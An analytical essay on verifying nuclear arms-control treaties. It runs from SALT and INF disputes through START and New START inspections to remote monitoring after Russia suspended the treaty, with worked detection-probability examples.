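An observer needs only one confirmed sighting to allege a breach of a total ban, but has to count the whole force to allege a breach of a ceiling. Suppose a satellite has a 20 percent chance of detecting each mobile launcher on a pass, independently of the others. If the ceiling is 100 launchers and the state has 120, the satellite will detect an average of 24 per pass, compared with 20 if the state were at the ceiling. The count typically varies by about four from pass to pass, so 24 sightings would not establish a breach. If the launchers are banned and the state is hiding 20, the satellite has about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of detecting at least one on a single pass.

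This advantage depends on recognising the weapon. The total ban on the SS-16 covered even its third stage, but the missile looked like the permitted SS-20, and the Soviet Union could keep the SS-16s it had already built. The INF Treaty left fewer innocent explanations for a sighting. Its data memorandum, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, lists support structures and equipment as well as missiles and launchers. If a state must eliminate all of these, a launcher found years later is a breach whether its crew is on alert, in training or looking after old stock.

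A ban is also harder to negotiate, because both sides have to give up the weapon. Pike and Rich describe this difficulty in the SALT II talks on new ICBMs. The United States first proposed banning all of them, but by the time the Soviet delegation was willing to accept a total ban, the United States wanted room for its own MX missile. The two sides settled on allowing one new type each, which led to the dispute over the SS-25.

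### Location and slow construction

Some weapons depend on large structures that take years to build. SALT II barred both sides from starting new fixed ICBM launchers or moving existing ones, since satellites would detect the excavation long before a missile arrived. But the two sides can still dispute what an excavation is for. Under a similar ban in SALT I, the two governments argued over new Soviet silos built for launch control. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) discusses this case.

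The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 applied the idea to radars. It aimed to stop either side from defending its whole territory against missiles. Such a defence would need large phased-array radars, which use thousands of small transmitters to track hundreds of objects at once. These radars take years to build, while a state could produce and deploy the interceptor missiles much faster. The treaty therefore required future early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, where they could warn of an attack but would be badly placed to guide a defence of the interior. The treaty exempted radars for tracking objects in space and for national technical means of verification.

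In early 1983 American analysts identified a large phased-array radar under construction at Abalakova, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. According to Pike and Rich, it stood about 750 kilometres from the Mongolian border and apparently faced the North Pacific, so its beam would cover most of eastern Siberia. It was in the wrong place for an early-warning radar and faced the wrong way. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites.

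The dispute was therefore about the exemption, which depended on the radar's purpose. Pike and Rich thought the radar was poorly suited to most purposes. They estimated that it could track fewer than 10 percent of satellites in orbit, and that missiles fired from the Bering Sea at eastern Siberia would stay below its horizon. It also had only one face, which was odd for a radar meant to defend missile fields. They concluded that it probably guided anti-satellite weapons, which would have made the Soviet explanation roughly true.

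The US government was more confident. The Reagan Library's January 1984 fact sheet called the radar "almost certainly" a violation. The White House's February 1985 directive omitted "almost certainly", citing continued construction and the lack of a credible alternative explanation. In his March 1987 report, Reagan added that the radar closed the last gap in the Soviet network for detecting and tracking ballistic missiles. In October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet legislature that the radar violated the treaty.

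The American finding held up because it relied on location and direction, which nobody could hide or seriously dispute. Pike and Rich themselves accepted that the radar was inconsistent with the early-warning rule. Slow construction also helped. The building's exterior appeared complete only in 1986, so the United States had several years to object before the radar could work. But the phrase "oriented outward" was not perfectly clear. Pike and Rich thought that two American early-warning radars under construction in Georgia and Texas might break the same rule, because their 240-degree coverage took in much of the United States. They suggested replacing the phrase with numbers.

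### The SS-25 and the 5 percent rule

Numerical limits do not always settle disputes, as SALT II's limit on new missiles showed. The treaty allowed each side to flight-test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing types in its number of stages, in whether any stage used liquid or solid fuel, or by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. The Carter administration had first wanted to ban nearly all modifications, but the Defense Department had its own modernisation plans. Negotiators settled on 5 percent partly because smaller differences would be hard to detect with photographs and remote monitoring.

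The Soviet Union began testing the ten-warhead SS-24 in October 1982 and declared it as its one new type. On 8 February 1983 it tested a second missile, the single-warhead SS-25. When the United States objected, Soviet officials said that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a three-stage solid-fuel missile from the 1960s, and that American estimates of the SS-13's throw-weight were wrong.

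This answer was clever because the United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight or throw-weight. Compliance with a 5 percent rule can be checked only as precisely as the older missile has been measured. Suppose analysts estimate the old missile's throw-weight at 100 units, give or take 15, and the new one's at 110, give or take 3. The new missile's throw-weight could then be anywhere from 7 percent below the old one's to 33 percent above it.

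A second rule did not depend on the SS-13. If an existing type of missile carried one warhead and had a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. Otherwise the missile's owner might have room to add more warheads quickly. Early reports put the SS-25's reentry vehicle at 40 to 50 percent. The US government could therefore argue that the missile broke the treaty either as a second new type or as an old type with too light a reentry vehicle. Soviet officials replied that the real reentry vehicle weighed more than half of the throw-weight, and implied that the tests had used a lighter instrument package. The American finding on this point in January 1984 relied on the only test for which data were available.

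The tests behind the firm 1985 finding that the SS-25 was a new type would have improved the American figures for that missile, but the public findings do not explain how the government resolved the uncertainty about the SS-13. That October, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed that the SS-25 was being deployed and called it an "unquestionable violation". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges* reported that the United States rejected the Soviet explanation because the two missiles differed in size, range and propellant. Only the difference in size clearly supports the American case. Range is not in the treaty's definition. A change of propellant counts only if a stage switches between liquid and solid fuel, and both missiles used solid fuel.

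Pike and Rich thought the Soviet Union had probably planned to use the SS-13 as a loophole when it negotiated the treaty. They also blamed the American drafters, who could have listed which old missiles each side was allowed to modernise. A list would have been cruder than a percentage but much easier to apply. If the list had left out the SS-13, the Soviet Union could not have presented the SS-25 as a permitted modernisation of it.

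### Encrypted telemetry

Analysts calculated throw-weight partly from telemetry, so they needed to read it to check the 5 percent rule. The CIA wanted SALT II to ban encryption completely. The Carter administration did not seek a complete ban, which would have restricted American tests too, and the United States and the Soviet Union compromised. Each country could encrypt its telemetry except where this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

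The treaty does not specify when encryption impedes verification. A missile in flight typically transmits on 40 to 60 channels, and some of the data, such as readings related to accuracy, are unrelated to the limits. The Soviet Union heavily encrypted two SS-18 tests in 1978, on 29 July and 21 December. To clarify the rule before the treaty was signed, US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a note stating that encryption on those two dates had impeded verification. Dobrynin accepted the note, but Moscow would not directly acknowledge that doing the same again would break the treaty. A US Senate staff report later warned that the two sides had not agreed on criteria for judging when encryption impedes verification.

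From 1981 the Soviet Union reportedly encrypted much of the telemetry from its new missiles, including the SS-24 and SS-25. Published estimates of the encrypted share ranged from 30 to 98 percent. The January 1984 report found that the encryption was a violation, without the "probably" it used in its SS-16 finding. The Soviet Union answered that its encryption did not impede verification, and reportedly offered to discuss the matter if the United States said which channels it needed. American officials replied that the Soviet Union already knew which channels those were.

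Under this wording, only the United States could know whether encryption had impeded its monitoring, and it could not prove this without revealing what American analysts could and could not learn by other means. Pike and Rich thought the American charge was probably justified. They still recommended naming the channels, because naming them would give little away if the Soviet Union was already blocking them. This is a fair point, but a list would also have told Soviet engineers which measurements American radars could not supply. A complete ban on encryption would have avoided the argument, because an observer can tell that a signal is unreadable without explaining why it matters.

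### The Backfire production limit

A history of the talks reproduced by The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes an earlier plan to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. The United States and the Soviet Union then disagreed over whether the Backfire bomber was a heavy bomber. They left it out of the total, and the United States relied instead on Brezhnev's assurance that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year.

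The limit of 30 aircraft a year is exact, but an observer outside the factory cannot count aircraft on the assembly line. Analysts have to estimate production from the aircraft they see on the airfield and at bases, allowing for crashes and retirements. The assurance also does not specify whether an aircraft counts in the year it was finished, the year it first flew or the year the air force received it. A small excess would be very hard to prove. If the factory built 32 a year for five years, it would exceed the limit by ten aircraft, and an analyst who estimated a fleet of 200 to within 5 percent could be off by ten.

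In 1987 Reagan reported that the Soviet Union had "evidently" built "slightly more" than 30 a year until 1984. The public report gives no yearly figures and does not explain how the government reached this conclusion. Censors removed most of the passage on production from the 1985 directive. Neither document, as released, records a Soviet answer on this point.

The promise not to give the Backfire intercontinental reach was even harder to judge. The United States objected when Soviet air force Backfires flew temporarily from Arctic bases in 1983 and 1984. Naval Backfires had used the same bases since 1975. The directive acknowledges that its finding relied on the American estimate of the aircraft's range, so the Soviet Union could have answered the charge by disputing that estimate.

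### What an easy count leaves out

SALT I froze the number of strategic missile launchers, which are easy to see, but did not limit the warheads on them. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* explains that the United States developed MIRVs while the start of the talks was delayed, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and that the agreements then allowed the number of warheads to grow greatly. Both sides could keep to the launcher limit while increasing the number of targets they could strike.

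SALT II's multiple-warhead rules only partly closed this gap. In 1979 the United States had 550 launchers for its MIRVed Minuteman III missile. They carried 1,650 warheads, three per missile, but would have carried 3,850 with seven per missile, the most tested on that missile, without any change in the launcher count. The United States promised to stay at three, but the nose cones hid the warheads from Soviet satellites. Pike and Rich noted that SALT II also left both sides free to improve missile accuracy, which they considered far more important than the disputed weight of the SS-25's reentry vehicle.

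Counting rules can also include weapons that do not exist. SALT II counted each bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles as carrying the most that any bomber of its type could carry on one mission, even if it carried none. It needed a special clause to exclude 177 partly dismantled American launchers for the retired Atlas and Titan I missiles. Limits that use the computing spent on training an AI model as a stand-in for its abilities could also overstate or understate what the model can do.

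START I extended the approach to warheads. One of its interim limits was 7,950 warheads "attributed" to deployed missiles and bombers, according to the text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor. The two sides agreed on a number of warheads for each type, so a missile could count for more or fewer than it carried. New START later counted the warheads actually on each missile, which gave a more accurate total but required inspectors to check it.

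## What do on-site inspections settle, and what do they leave open?

In an on-site inspection, one party's inspectors visit the other party's sites to check a declaration or a suspicion. The great majority of visits check declarations. The inspected state first gives the inspectors a list of its weapons and their locations, and they compare it with what they find. The Congressional Research Service points out that inspections under START I confirmed information that satellites and declarations had already supplied, and were not meant to be an independent source.

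Suppose a state declares 30 missiles at a base. Satellites watch the base for months to see whether the buildings, traffic and launchers fit that number, and inspectors then arrive at short notice and count. If the state has ten more missiles, it cannot safely keep them at the base, so it needs another site with its own guards, shelters and crews. Satellites may find that site. Even one missile there is a breach, whether or not the state is under its limit, because the treaty requires every missile to be at a declared place. OTA stressed that inspections push cheating into places where it costs more and gives intelligence agencies something new to look for.

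### Checking the list under the INF Treaty

Before the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had almost no experience of inspecting each other's forces. The 1986 Stockholm Document let European and North American states inspect large military exercises, but they made only five inspections in 1987, including one by the United States. In the INF Treaty's first full year, the two countries had the right to make more than 340 inspections, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's history for the American inspection agency.

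The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and support equipment as of 1 November 1987, with their locations, and updated the figures once the treaty was in force. From 1 July 1988, inspectors had 60 days to visit the 130 declared Soviet sites and 31 declared American sites. American teams of ten flew to Moscow or the Siberian city of Ulan-Ude, where Soviet escorts met them and stayed with them throughout.

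States then had to keep the lists correct as the missiles moved. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, a state had to give 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles, report each transfer within 48 hours of completing it, and supply a full set of new figures every six months. This let inspectors check the declarations against each other. If a base had declared 20 missiles and then reported sending 12 away for destruction, the next team should have found eight.

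Inspectors also watched missiles being destroyed. In August 1988 the agency's director, Roland Lajoie, took a team to the Kapustin Yar test site to see the first Soviet missile destroyed. The Soviet crew had opened both ends of the canister, and Lajoie recalls in *The INF Treaty* that his inspectors took measurements to check that the missile inside was an SS-20. By the end of May 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

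These visits established that the declared missiles no longer existed. They could not establish that the original list had been complete.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Votkinsk plant in the Urals had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and continued to assemble the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, and a satellite picture of a canister leaving the plant could not show which missile it held. The Soviet Union might therefore have kept building SS-20s under cover of SS-25 production.

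The treaty dealt with this through portal monitoring, in which inspectors were continuously stationed at a factory's exits to check what left. Up to 30 Americans lived at Votkinsk and watched the gate day and night, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The treaty allowed this for up to 13 years. START I used a similar system, with a fence around the whole plant and a single gate that every vehicle large enough to carry a missile stage had to use. Scales and measuring equipment at the gate helped inspectors decide which vehicles needed checking.

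Inspectors at Votkinsk could also X-ray missile containers, but in March 1990 the Soviet side refused to let them X-ray three. Secretary of State James Baker complained to Shevardnadze, according to a Los Angeles Times report that month. The refusal left the containers' contents unverified, but Baker could cite three known containers and a known date, a far more specific complaint than satellites could have supported.

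At Votkinsk, portal monitoring replaced an estimate of the missiles leaving the plant with a count. Satellites had covered the plant only part of the time, and when it was busy, analysts had struggled to tell vehicles carrying missiles from those carrying something else. But portal monitoring cannot reveal anything about a second factory that inspectors do not suspect exists.

### Following one missile under START I

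START I allowed mobile ICBMs but limited the warheads on them to 1,100 for each side. Seeing a mobile missile therefore could not establish compliance or a violation unless the observer knew whether it was one of the permitted ones. The United States was also unsure how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before the treaty, and worried that some might never appear on any list.

Under the treaty, every mobile ICBM had a serial number, or "unique identifier". American inspectors at Votkinsk counted each new missile as it left the plant, and the shared database recorded its number and base. If a missile moved to another facility, the Soviet Union, later Russia, had to give notice at least 24 hours before it left and report its arrival within 48 hours. If it left its base on an exercise, notice was due within 18 hours of the start and within eight hours of the end. Inspectors could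 then visit the base and check that the returning missiles were the ones that belonged there. When a missile was retired, its owner had to destroy it by an agreed procedure.

This made "hot bunking" much riskier, because an extra launcher rotated through a legal base would carry a missile whose number was not on that base's list. Each side could also keep no more than 250 mobile ICBMs and 110 launchers for them outside the deployed force, which limited how quickly it could expand that force.

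In 1990 OTA reported that experts had not fully settled whether a cheater could forge a tag or move it from one missile to another. OTA also discussed reading the tags before every flight test, so that a missile from a secret factory could never be tested. Experts disagreed about whether the Soviet armed forces would deploy missiles from a production line whose missiles had never been flight-tested.

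The treaty also provided for suspect-site inspections to confirm that nobody was secretly assembling mobile ICBMs. Despite the name, inspectors could visit only a small number of sites already listed in the database, not any site they suspected. These visits and routine data checks were together limited to 15 a year, and no facility had to accept more than two a year. OTA thought a right to go "anytime, anywhere" impractical, chiefly because the United States would have had to accept the same visits. Preparing some tens of American sites might cost a few hundred million dollars, but preparing many hundreds could cost tens of billions. Searches of private companies' premises also raised constitutional questions.

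Even at a declared site, inspectors sometimes could not confirm that a missile was within its warhead limit. START I let the host cover a missile's warheads as long as inspectors could still tell that there were no more than the treaty attributed to that type. In 2005 the State Department reported that some Russian covers were too large for inspectors to tell. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) cites that report and also describes a dispute with a better outcome. Russia had kept SS-25 launchers for long periods outside the small areas where the treaty allowed them to be based. The United States called this a violation, and Russia eventually agreed to inspections at the place where it had kept the launchers.

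### A New START visit

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections of bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight were "Type Two" inspections of sites that held non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots, repair facilities and test ranges. In the treaty's first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17, and the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications.

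On a Type One visit to an ICBM base, the inspectors named the base, and the host then had up to 24 hours to prepare it. Because the database gave only the total number of warheads on all the missiles there, the inspectors began with a briefing on how many each missile carried, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). They then chose one missile. The host placed a separate cover over each warhead to hide its design, and the inspectors counted the covers. If the briefing had given four warheads for that missile and the inspectors counted five, the declaration was false.

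The host had to state a number for every missile before learning which one the inspectors would open, so any false number risked being discovered. Inspectors could also read serial numbers, whose use New START extended from mobile ICBMs to all the missiles and heavy bombers it limited. If the host said that an object on the missile was not a warhead, inspectors could test it with a neutron detector, though the Heritage Foundation warned that such detectors might miss a warhead made with highly enriched uranium.

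### What ten checks a year can find

Suppose a state has 300 deployed missiles and has put more warheads than declared on 15 of them. Inspectors choose ten different missiles at random over a year. The chance that the first is correctly declared is 285/300. If it is, the chance for the second is 284/299, and so on down to 276/291 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.594, so the inspectors have about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. If 15 missiles stay overloaded for three years and each year's draw is independent, the chance of finding at least one over that period is 1 − 0.594³, or about 79 percent.

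A larger breach is much harder to hide. If each overloaded missile carries three extra warheads, 15 missiles add 45 warheads, or 3 percent of New START's limit of 1,550. To add 180 warheads, the state would have to overload 60 missiles, and ten checks in a year would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Even if detection is not certain, a government could decide that 45 extra warheads are not worth the risk.

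Bryan Smith, who analysed the treaty for the Senate intelligence committee, thought such a sample close to useless for judging the total. In *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020), he points out that ten checks covered only 2 to 3 percent of the force. Finding one overloaded missile would not show that Russia had more than 1,550 warheads, nor would ten accurate declarations show that it was within the limit. Both points are correct, but inspectors can still use a sample to estimate how large a hidden excess is likely to be. After three years without finding an overloaded missile, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about a tenth of the missiles were overloaded. A single false declaration would also be serious, even if the total were legal.

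The calculation also assumes that inspectors can choose any missile and that the host cannot remove extra warheads before they arrive. The Heritage Foundation objected that New START gave the host 24 hours to prepare a site, when START I had given only nine. It also noted that mobile launchers at maintenance facilities were exempt from warhead checks, and suggested that Russia might declare whole bases to be maintenance facilities. This seems unlikely to have worked, because New START allowed deployed mobile missiles only at ICBM bases and the United States would have seen the unusual designation in the database.

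The calculation's most serious omission is undeclared missiles, because it counts only the 300 that were declared. If the state hides another 15 at an undeclared depot, no number of visits to declared bases will find them. Intelligence has to find the depot, and New START gave inspectors no right to inspect it.

### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

Something similar happened under the INF Treaty, which banned the SS-23, a mobile missile with a range of at least 500 kilometres. Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, reports in *The SS-23 Issue* that the Soviet Union declared 200 of them when it signed the treaty and 239 when the treaty entered into force. American inspectors monitored the destruction of all 239, which Moscow declared complete in October 1989. On 23 February 1990, the Bush administration told Congress that the treaty was meeting its goal "under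 condition of strict verification", as quoted in a Los Angeles Times commentary that April.

On 7 March, East Germany acknowledged that it had 24 SS-23s and said it would destroy them, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported the next day. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had them, and Soviet officials confirmed the transfers later that month. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) puts the total at 72, with 24 in each country, and dates the transfers to two years before the signing. A Federation of American Scientists page gives a total of at least 120, while Hyde reported in September 1990 that the latest count was below 50. The figure of 24 per country matches East Germany's own count, and a total of 72 would mean that the three allies had nearly a third as many SS-23s as the Soviet Union had declared.

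American inspectors had been working in two of these countries, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where Richter's figures show seven declared Soviet bases for the SS-23 and a related missile, the SS-12. But the treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and its inspections did not cover their allies' missiles. The inspectors' list therefore included SS-23s on declared Soviet bases in East Germany but not identical missiles on East German bases.

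Intelligence did not fill the gap left by inspections. Hyde wrote that the United States had "no inkling" of the surviving missiles until the East Europeans supplied the information. An Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990) says that Washington questioned Moscow after an East German news report about the missiles. The Los Angeles Times says that the administration found evidence of SS-23 components in East Germany the week before the announcement. Both accounts can be true, and in either case the discovery came as communist rule was collapsing in Eastern Europe. Hyde thought the United States would otherwise have remained "totally in the dark".

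It was less clear whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Hyde accepted that a transfer before the signing would not technically have violated it, because the receiving countries were not parties. He still thought Moscow had withheld facts the Senate needed to decide on ratification. The Federation of American Scientists describes the missiles as Soviet-controlled and accuses Moscow of falsifying its data. If Soviet forces did still control the missiles, they would have belonged on the Soviet list wherever they stood. Some American officials suspected an oversight and told the Los Angeles Times in March 1990 that the missiles might simply have got "lost". Hyde doubted that old intelligence could establish even the date of the transfers, because nobody had been looking for the missiles at the time.

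### Why states refuse wider access

Wider inspection rights would close some of these gaps, but a state may refuse them even if it is keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure the other side of compliance, but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, no agreement is possible, even if both would prefer to stop building weapons. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

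An enemy gains little from learning that a state has 200 mobile missile launchers, but could destroy them if it knew their current locations. If continuous tracking were the only way to count the launchers, the state would have good reason to refuse a limit on them.

Warheads raise a similar problem. In *Everything Counts* (2022), Pomper, Alberque and colleagues note that warhead designs are among a nuclear state's most closely held secrets and that warhead movements are especially sensitive. The observer also has secrets to protect, and OTA warned that confronting Moscow with evidence of a breach could reveal how the United States had obtained that evidence.

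Careful design can let inspectors verify limits without revealing information that would help an attacker. START I did not require notice of a mobile-missile exercise until 18 hours after it began, by which time the launchers could have dispersed. The delay did not affect the count, because inspectors could check the serial numbers when the missiles returned. Covering each warhead separately lets inspectors count warheads without seeing their design, and inspectors at a factory gate do not need to see the production line. For future limits on warheads, Pomper and colleagues propose a data exchange that uses cryptography to protect sensitive records.

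Another reply is that openness can make the inspected state safer. The Congressional Research Service suggests that sharing missile-test data under START I may have discouraged each side from assuming the worst about the other's missiles. A state whose rival overestimates its forces may face a larger arsenal as a result.

These replies are convincing for the United States and Russia, each of which could reveal where its bases are and still have enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. They are weaker for a state that depends on a few hidden weapons, or on its enemies' uncertainty about whether it has any. They are also weaker for visits to undeclared sites. A host can cover its warheads before an inspection because it knows what the inspectors have come to count, but it cannot prepare every building in the country this way.

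### Was New START's lighter regime enough?

New START dropped several of START I's verification measures. Critics thought this was reckless, especially because the same amount of cheating matters more when the permitted forces are smaller.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits a year | 28 | 18 |
| Warhead checks a year | Up to 10 | Up to 10 |
| What a warhead check shows | No more warheads than the treaty attributes to the type | The number on that missile |
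| Time for the host to prepare | 9 hours | 24 hours |
| New mobile missiles | Inspectors at the factory gate | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |
| Serial numbers | Mobile ICBMs | All missiles and heavy bombers under the treaty |
| Mobile-missile exercises | Notices, and inspections afterwards | Neither |
| Suspect-site visits | At listed sites | None |

The fall from 28 visits to 18 was partly a change in counting, because a Type One visit combined a data check and a warhead check, which START had counted as two inspections. Russia also had fewer sites to inspect, perhaps 34 instead of 60, so visits per site rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.53 a year. The maximum number of warhead checks stayed at ten, which covered a larger share of a smaller force.

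Smith's main objection was to the limit itself. START I attributed a set number of warheads to each type of missile, so American analysts could calculate the Russian total by counting missiles. New START counted only the warheads actually loaded, so either side could keep spare warheads in storage and add them quickly in a crisis. Smith cites an estimate that Russia could have increased the number of warheads on its missiles by a third this way. This is a serious weakness, but more inspections would not have fixed it, because the spare warheads and the empty places on the missiles were both legal. A limit on how many warheads the missiles could carry would have fixed it, but would also have restricted American forces.

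The loss of portal monitoring is harder to defend. American inspectors left Votkinsk in December 2009, as START I expired, and the United States then depended on Russian notices and its own satellites to count new mobile missiles. Russia also supplied the serial numbers, so, as some critics pointed out, the United States could not confirm that Russia had used each number only once. Smith argued that the Obama administration had given up the monitoring to save very little money. In 1991 the Defense Department had put the cost of operations at Votkinsk and Magna at $12.4 million a year. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, called the programme expensive and said it would not have detected the missile with which Russia later broke the INF Treaty. Smith replied that portal monitoring was meant to count declared production, while intelligence was meant to find hidden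 production.

Smith is right about this division of labour. The administration's better argument was that inspectors had little left to count. Russia was adding six or seven mobile missiles a year, whereas the Soviet Union had built dozens a year in the 1980s, and the United States had 15 years of records from START I. One inspector said months could go by at Votkinsk without a missile to inspect. At that rate, Russia would have struggled to reach its legal limit, let alone build a secret reserve.

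Smith conceded that Russia appeared to have complied with New START, though he added that "we've never found anything successfully hidden". New START's checks were at least as informative as START I's for deployed warheads but weaker for missiles in storage, and the treaty set no limit on how many missiles Russia could build and store. American confidence about the stored missiles therefore depended partly on Russian factories continuing to build them slowly.

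## What can be known once inspections stop?

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume them, Russia refused to open its bases. President Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, and on 28 February Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after inspections stopped.

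The limits stayed the same until then while the means of checking them disappeared in stages, so the period is a fairly good test of what a state can establish with national technical means (NTM) alone.

| Period | Inspections | Russian data and notifications | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2020 | Yes | Yes | Legally binding |
| March 2020 to February 2023 | None | Yes | Legally binding |
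| March 2023 to 5 February 2026 | None | None | Binding in Washington's view; Russia promised to observe them |
| Since 5 February 2026 | None | None | No legal limits |

Russia lost information too. The United States withheld its own data from March 2023 and its notifications from June, calling both steps lawful countermeasures.

### What the State Department could still conclude

The Senate made its consent to New START conditional on a report every January about Russian compliance. In its report for 2023, the State Department found that Russia had failed to allow inspections, as the treaty required. The department's next report, *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (January 2025), covers 2024.

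The State Department did not need intelligence for some of its findings for 2024. Russia had allowed no inspections, supplied no data and refused to convene the treaty's consultative commission. Because the department considered Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid, it stated without qualification that each refusal was a failure to comply.

The State Department was much less sure about the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. It was "unable to make a determination" that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2024. It had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in "any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits". But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year, and might have exceeded it "by a small number during portions of 2024". It called this "a serious compliance concern". That is a weaker charge than the "probable violation"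 of the SS-16 reports, because officials had not concluded that a breach was more likely than not.

The public report does not define "large-scale" or "small", and further details are in a classified annex. An excess of ten warheads would presumably be small and an excess of several hundred would be large, but outsiders cannot tell the smallest excess that the United States could confidently rule out.

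They cannot check the "high confidence" either, since no inspector has opened a Russian missile since then. The Bush administration sounded just as sure about the INF Treaty in February 1990, less than two weeks before East Germany acknowledged its SS-23s. The judgement about 2024 is probably better founded. The SS-23s were small mobile missiles in countries where nobody was looking for them, whereas a large breach of New START would have required a lot of work at bases that American satellites watched constantly.

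### Why warheads were harder than launchers

In its last declaration, Russia reported that as of 1 September 2022 it had 540 deployed missiles and bombers, against a limit of 700, and 1,549 warheads, against a limit of 1,550. Russia would have had to deploy 161 more missiles or bombers to exceed the first limit, but only two more warheads to exceed the second.

Deploying 161 more missiles would be hard to hide, even if Russia put them into empty launchers it already had. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) cites a Sandia National Laboratories estimate that loading an SS-18 into its silo took about 12 hours. The work needs cranes, support vehicles and extra security, all of which satellites can see.

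A crew can add a warhead to a missile that is already in its silo. Satellites may photograph the crew's vehicles, but similar vehicles come for maintenance, and the missile's nose cone looks the same afterwards. Morić and Korda argue that an unusual amount of apparent maintenance would itself look suspicious. This is a good reason to think that Russia could not have added hundreds of warheads unnoticed, but it does not rule out an unnoticed addition of five or ten.

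While Russia was still sending data, American analysts had a starting figure. Twice a year Russia declared its total number of deployed warheads, with separate totals for land-based and submarine missiles and a figure for each base. Between declarations, notifications showed when a missile entered or left deployment. If a submarine carrying 16 missiles with four warheads each goes into a long overhaul and the crew unloads the missiles, 64 warheads leave the count until the submarine returns to service. A satellite can photograph the submarine in dock, but without a notification analysts have to estimate when the missiles came out and how many warheads were on them. Unloading one submarine could take a country from just over the limit to well under it.

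Bombers caused less difficulty. Each counted as one warhead whatever it carried, so analysts only had to count the aircraft.

An estimate that is accurate enough to show that a country well below a limit is complying may not be accurate enough when the country is close to the limit. Suppose analysts can estimate the warhead total to within 5 percent. If their figure is 1,300, the true number is between 1,235 and 1,365, and the country is clearly complying. If their figure is 1,545, the true number could be anywhere from about 1,468 to 1,622, which is too wide a range to show whether the country is over the limit.

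The State Department acknowledged that inspections would not have settled the question completely either. But inspections discouraged false declarations, and the declarations supplied facts that the department said national technical means (NTM) could not provide on their own.

Morić and Korda argue from the January 2025 findings that remote monitoring could evidently detect significant violations for at least two years after the last inspection, without Russian cooperation. They date that inspection to 2021. If the right date is March 2020, the gap was nearly five years and the result is more impressive. But Russia was still sending data for the first three of those years, so American analysts began 2023 with a recent and detailed list of its forces. That list became less accurate as Russia retired, overhauled and replaced missiles, and by the time the treaty expired the last declaration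 was more than three years old.

### Russia's account

In August 2022 Russia argued that Western restrictions on flights and visas kept its inspectors from travelling and so gave the United States an advantage. The United States denied that the restrictions prevented Russian inspections.

In February 2023 Putin made a broader argument, that the United States wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia while it kept "trying to get to our nuclear facilities". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) also reports his claim that the two countries had signed the earlier treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base in December 2022, and Putin accused the West of helping. A state whose bases are under attack has an obvious reason to keep out inspectors from its enemy's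 main supplier. This explains why Russia refused visits better than it explains why data and notifications stopped, since those had never required anyone to enter a Russian base. Some of them did give locations, though, which a government at war might reasonably be nervous about sharing.

Russia also had a complaint, several years older, about American compliance. New START let a state remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it could no longer serve a nuclear role. The United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers this way. Russia said it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible, and that the United States would be over the limit of 800 launchers and bombers if the converted ones still counted. The United States said the conversions met the treaty's requirements.

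According to Morić and Korda, Russian inspectors had also objected to the hard covers that American crews placed over the warheads of the Trident II submarine missile, because the inspectors suspected that the missile could carry more than eight warheads. The State Department had made a similar complaint about Russian covers in 2005.

The complaint about conversions is serious because satellite images can show a launch tube but not whether a shipyard could restore it in a few weeks. It is still a weak reason for ending inspections. Russia had tolerated the dispute for years while inspections continued, and by ending them it gave up its own right to inspect the converted launchers.

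### After the treaty

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington let the treaty expire because, according to RTVE, it considered an agreement without China "obsolete". Moscow then said it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

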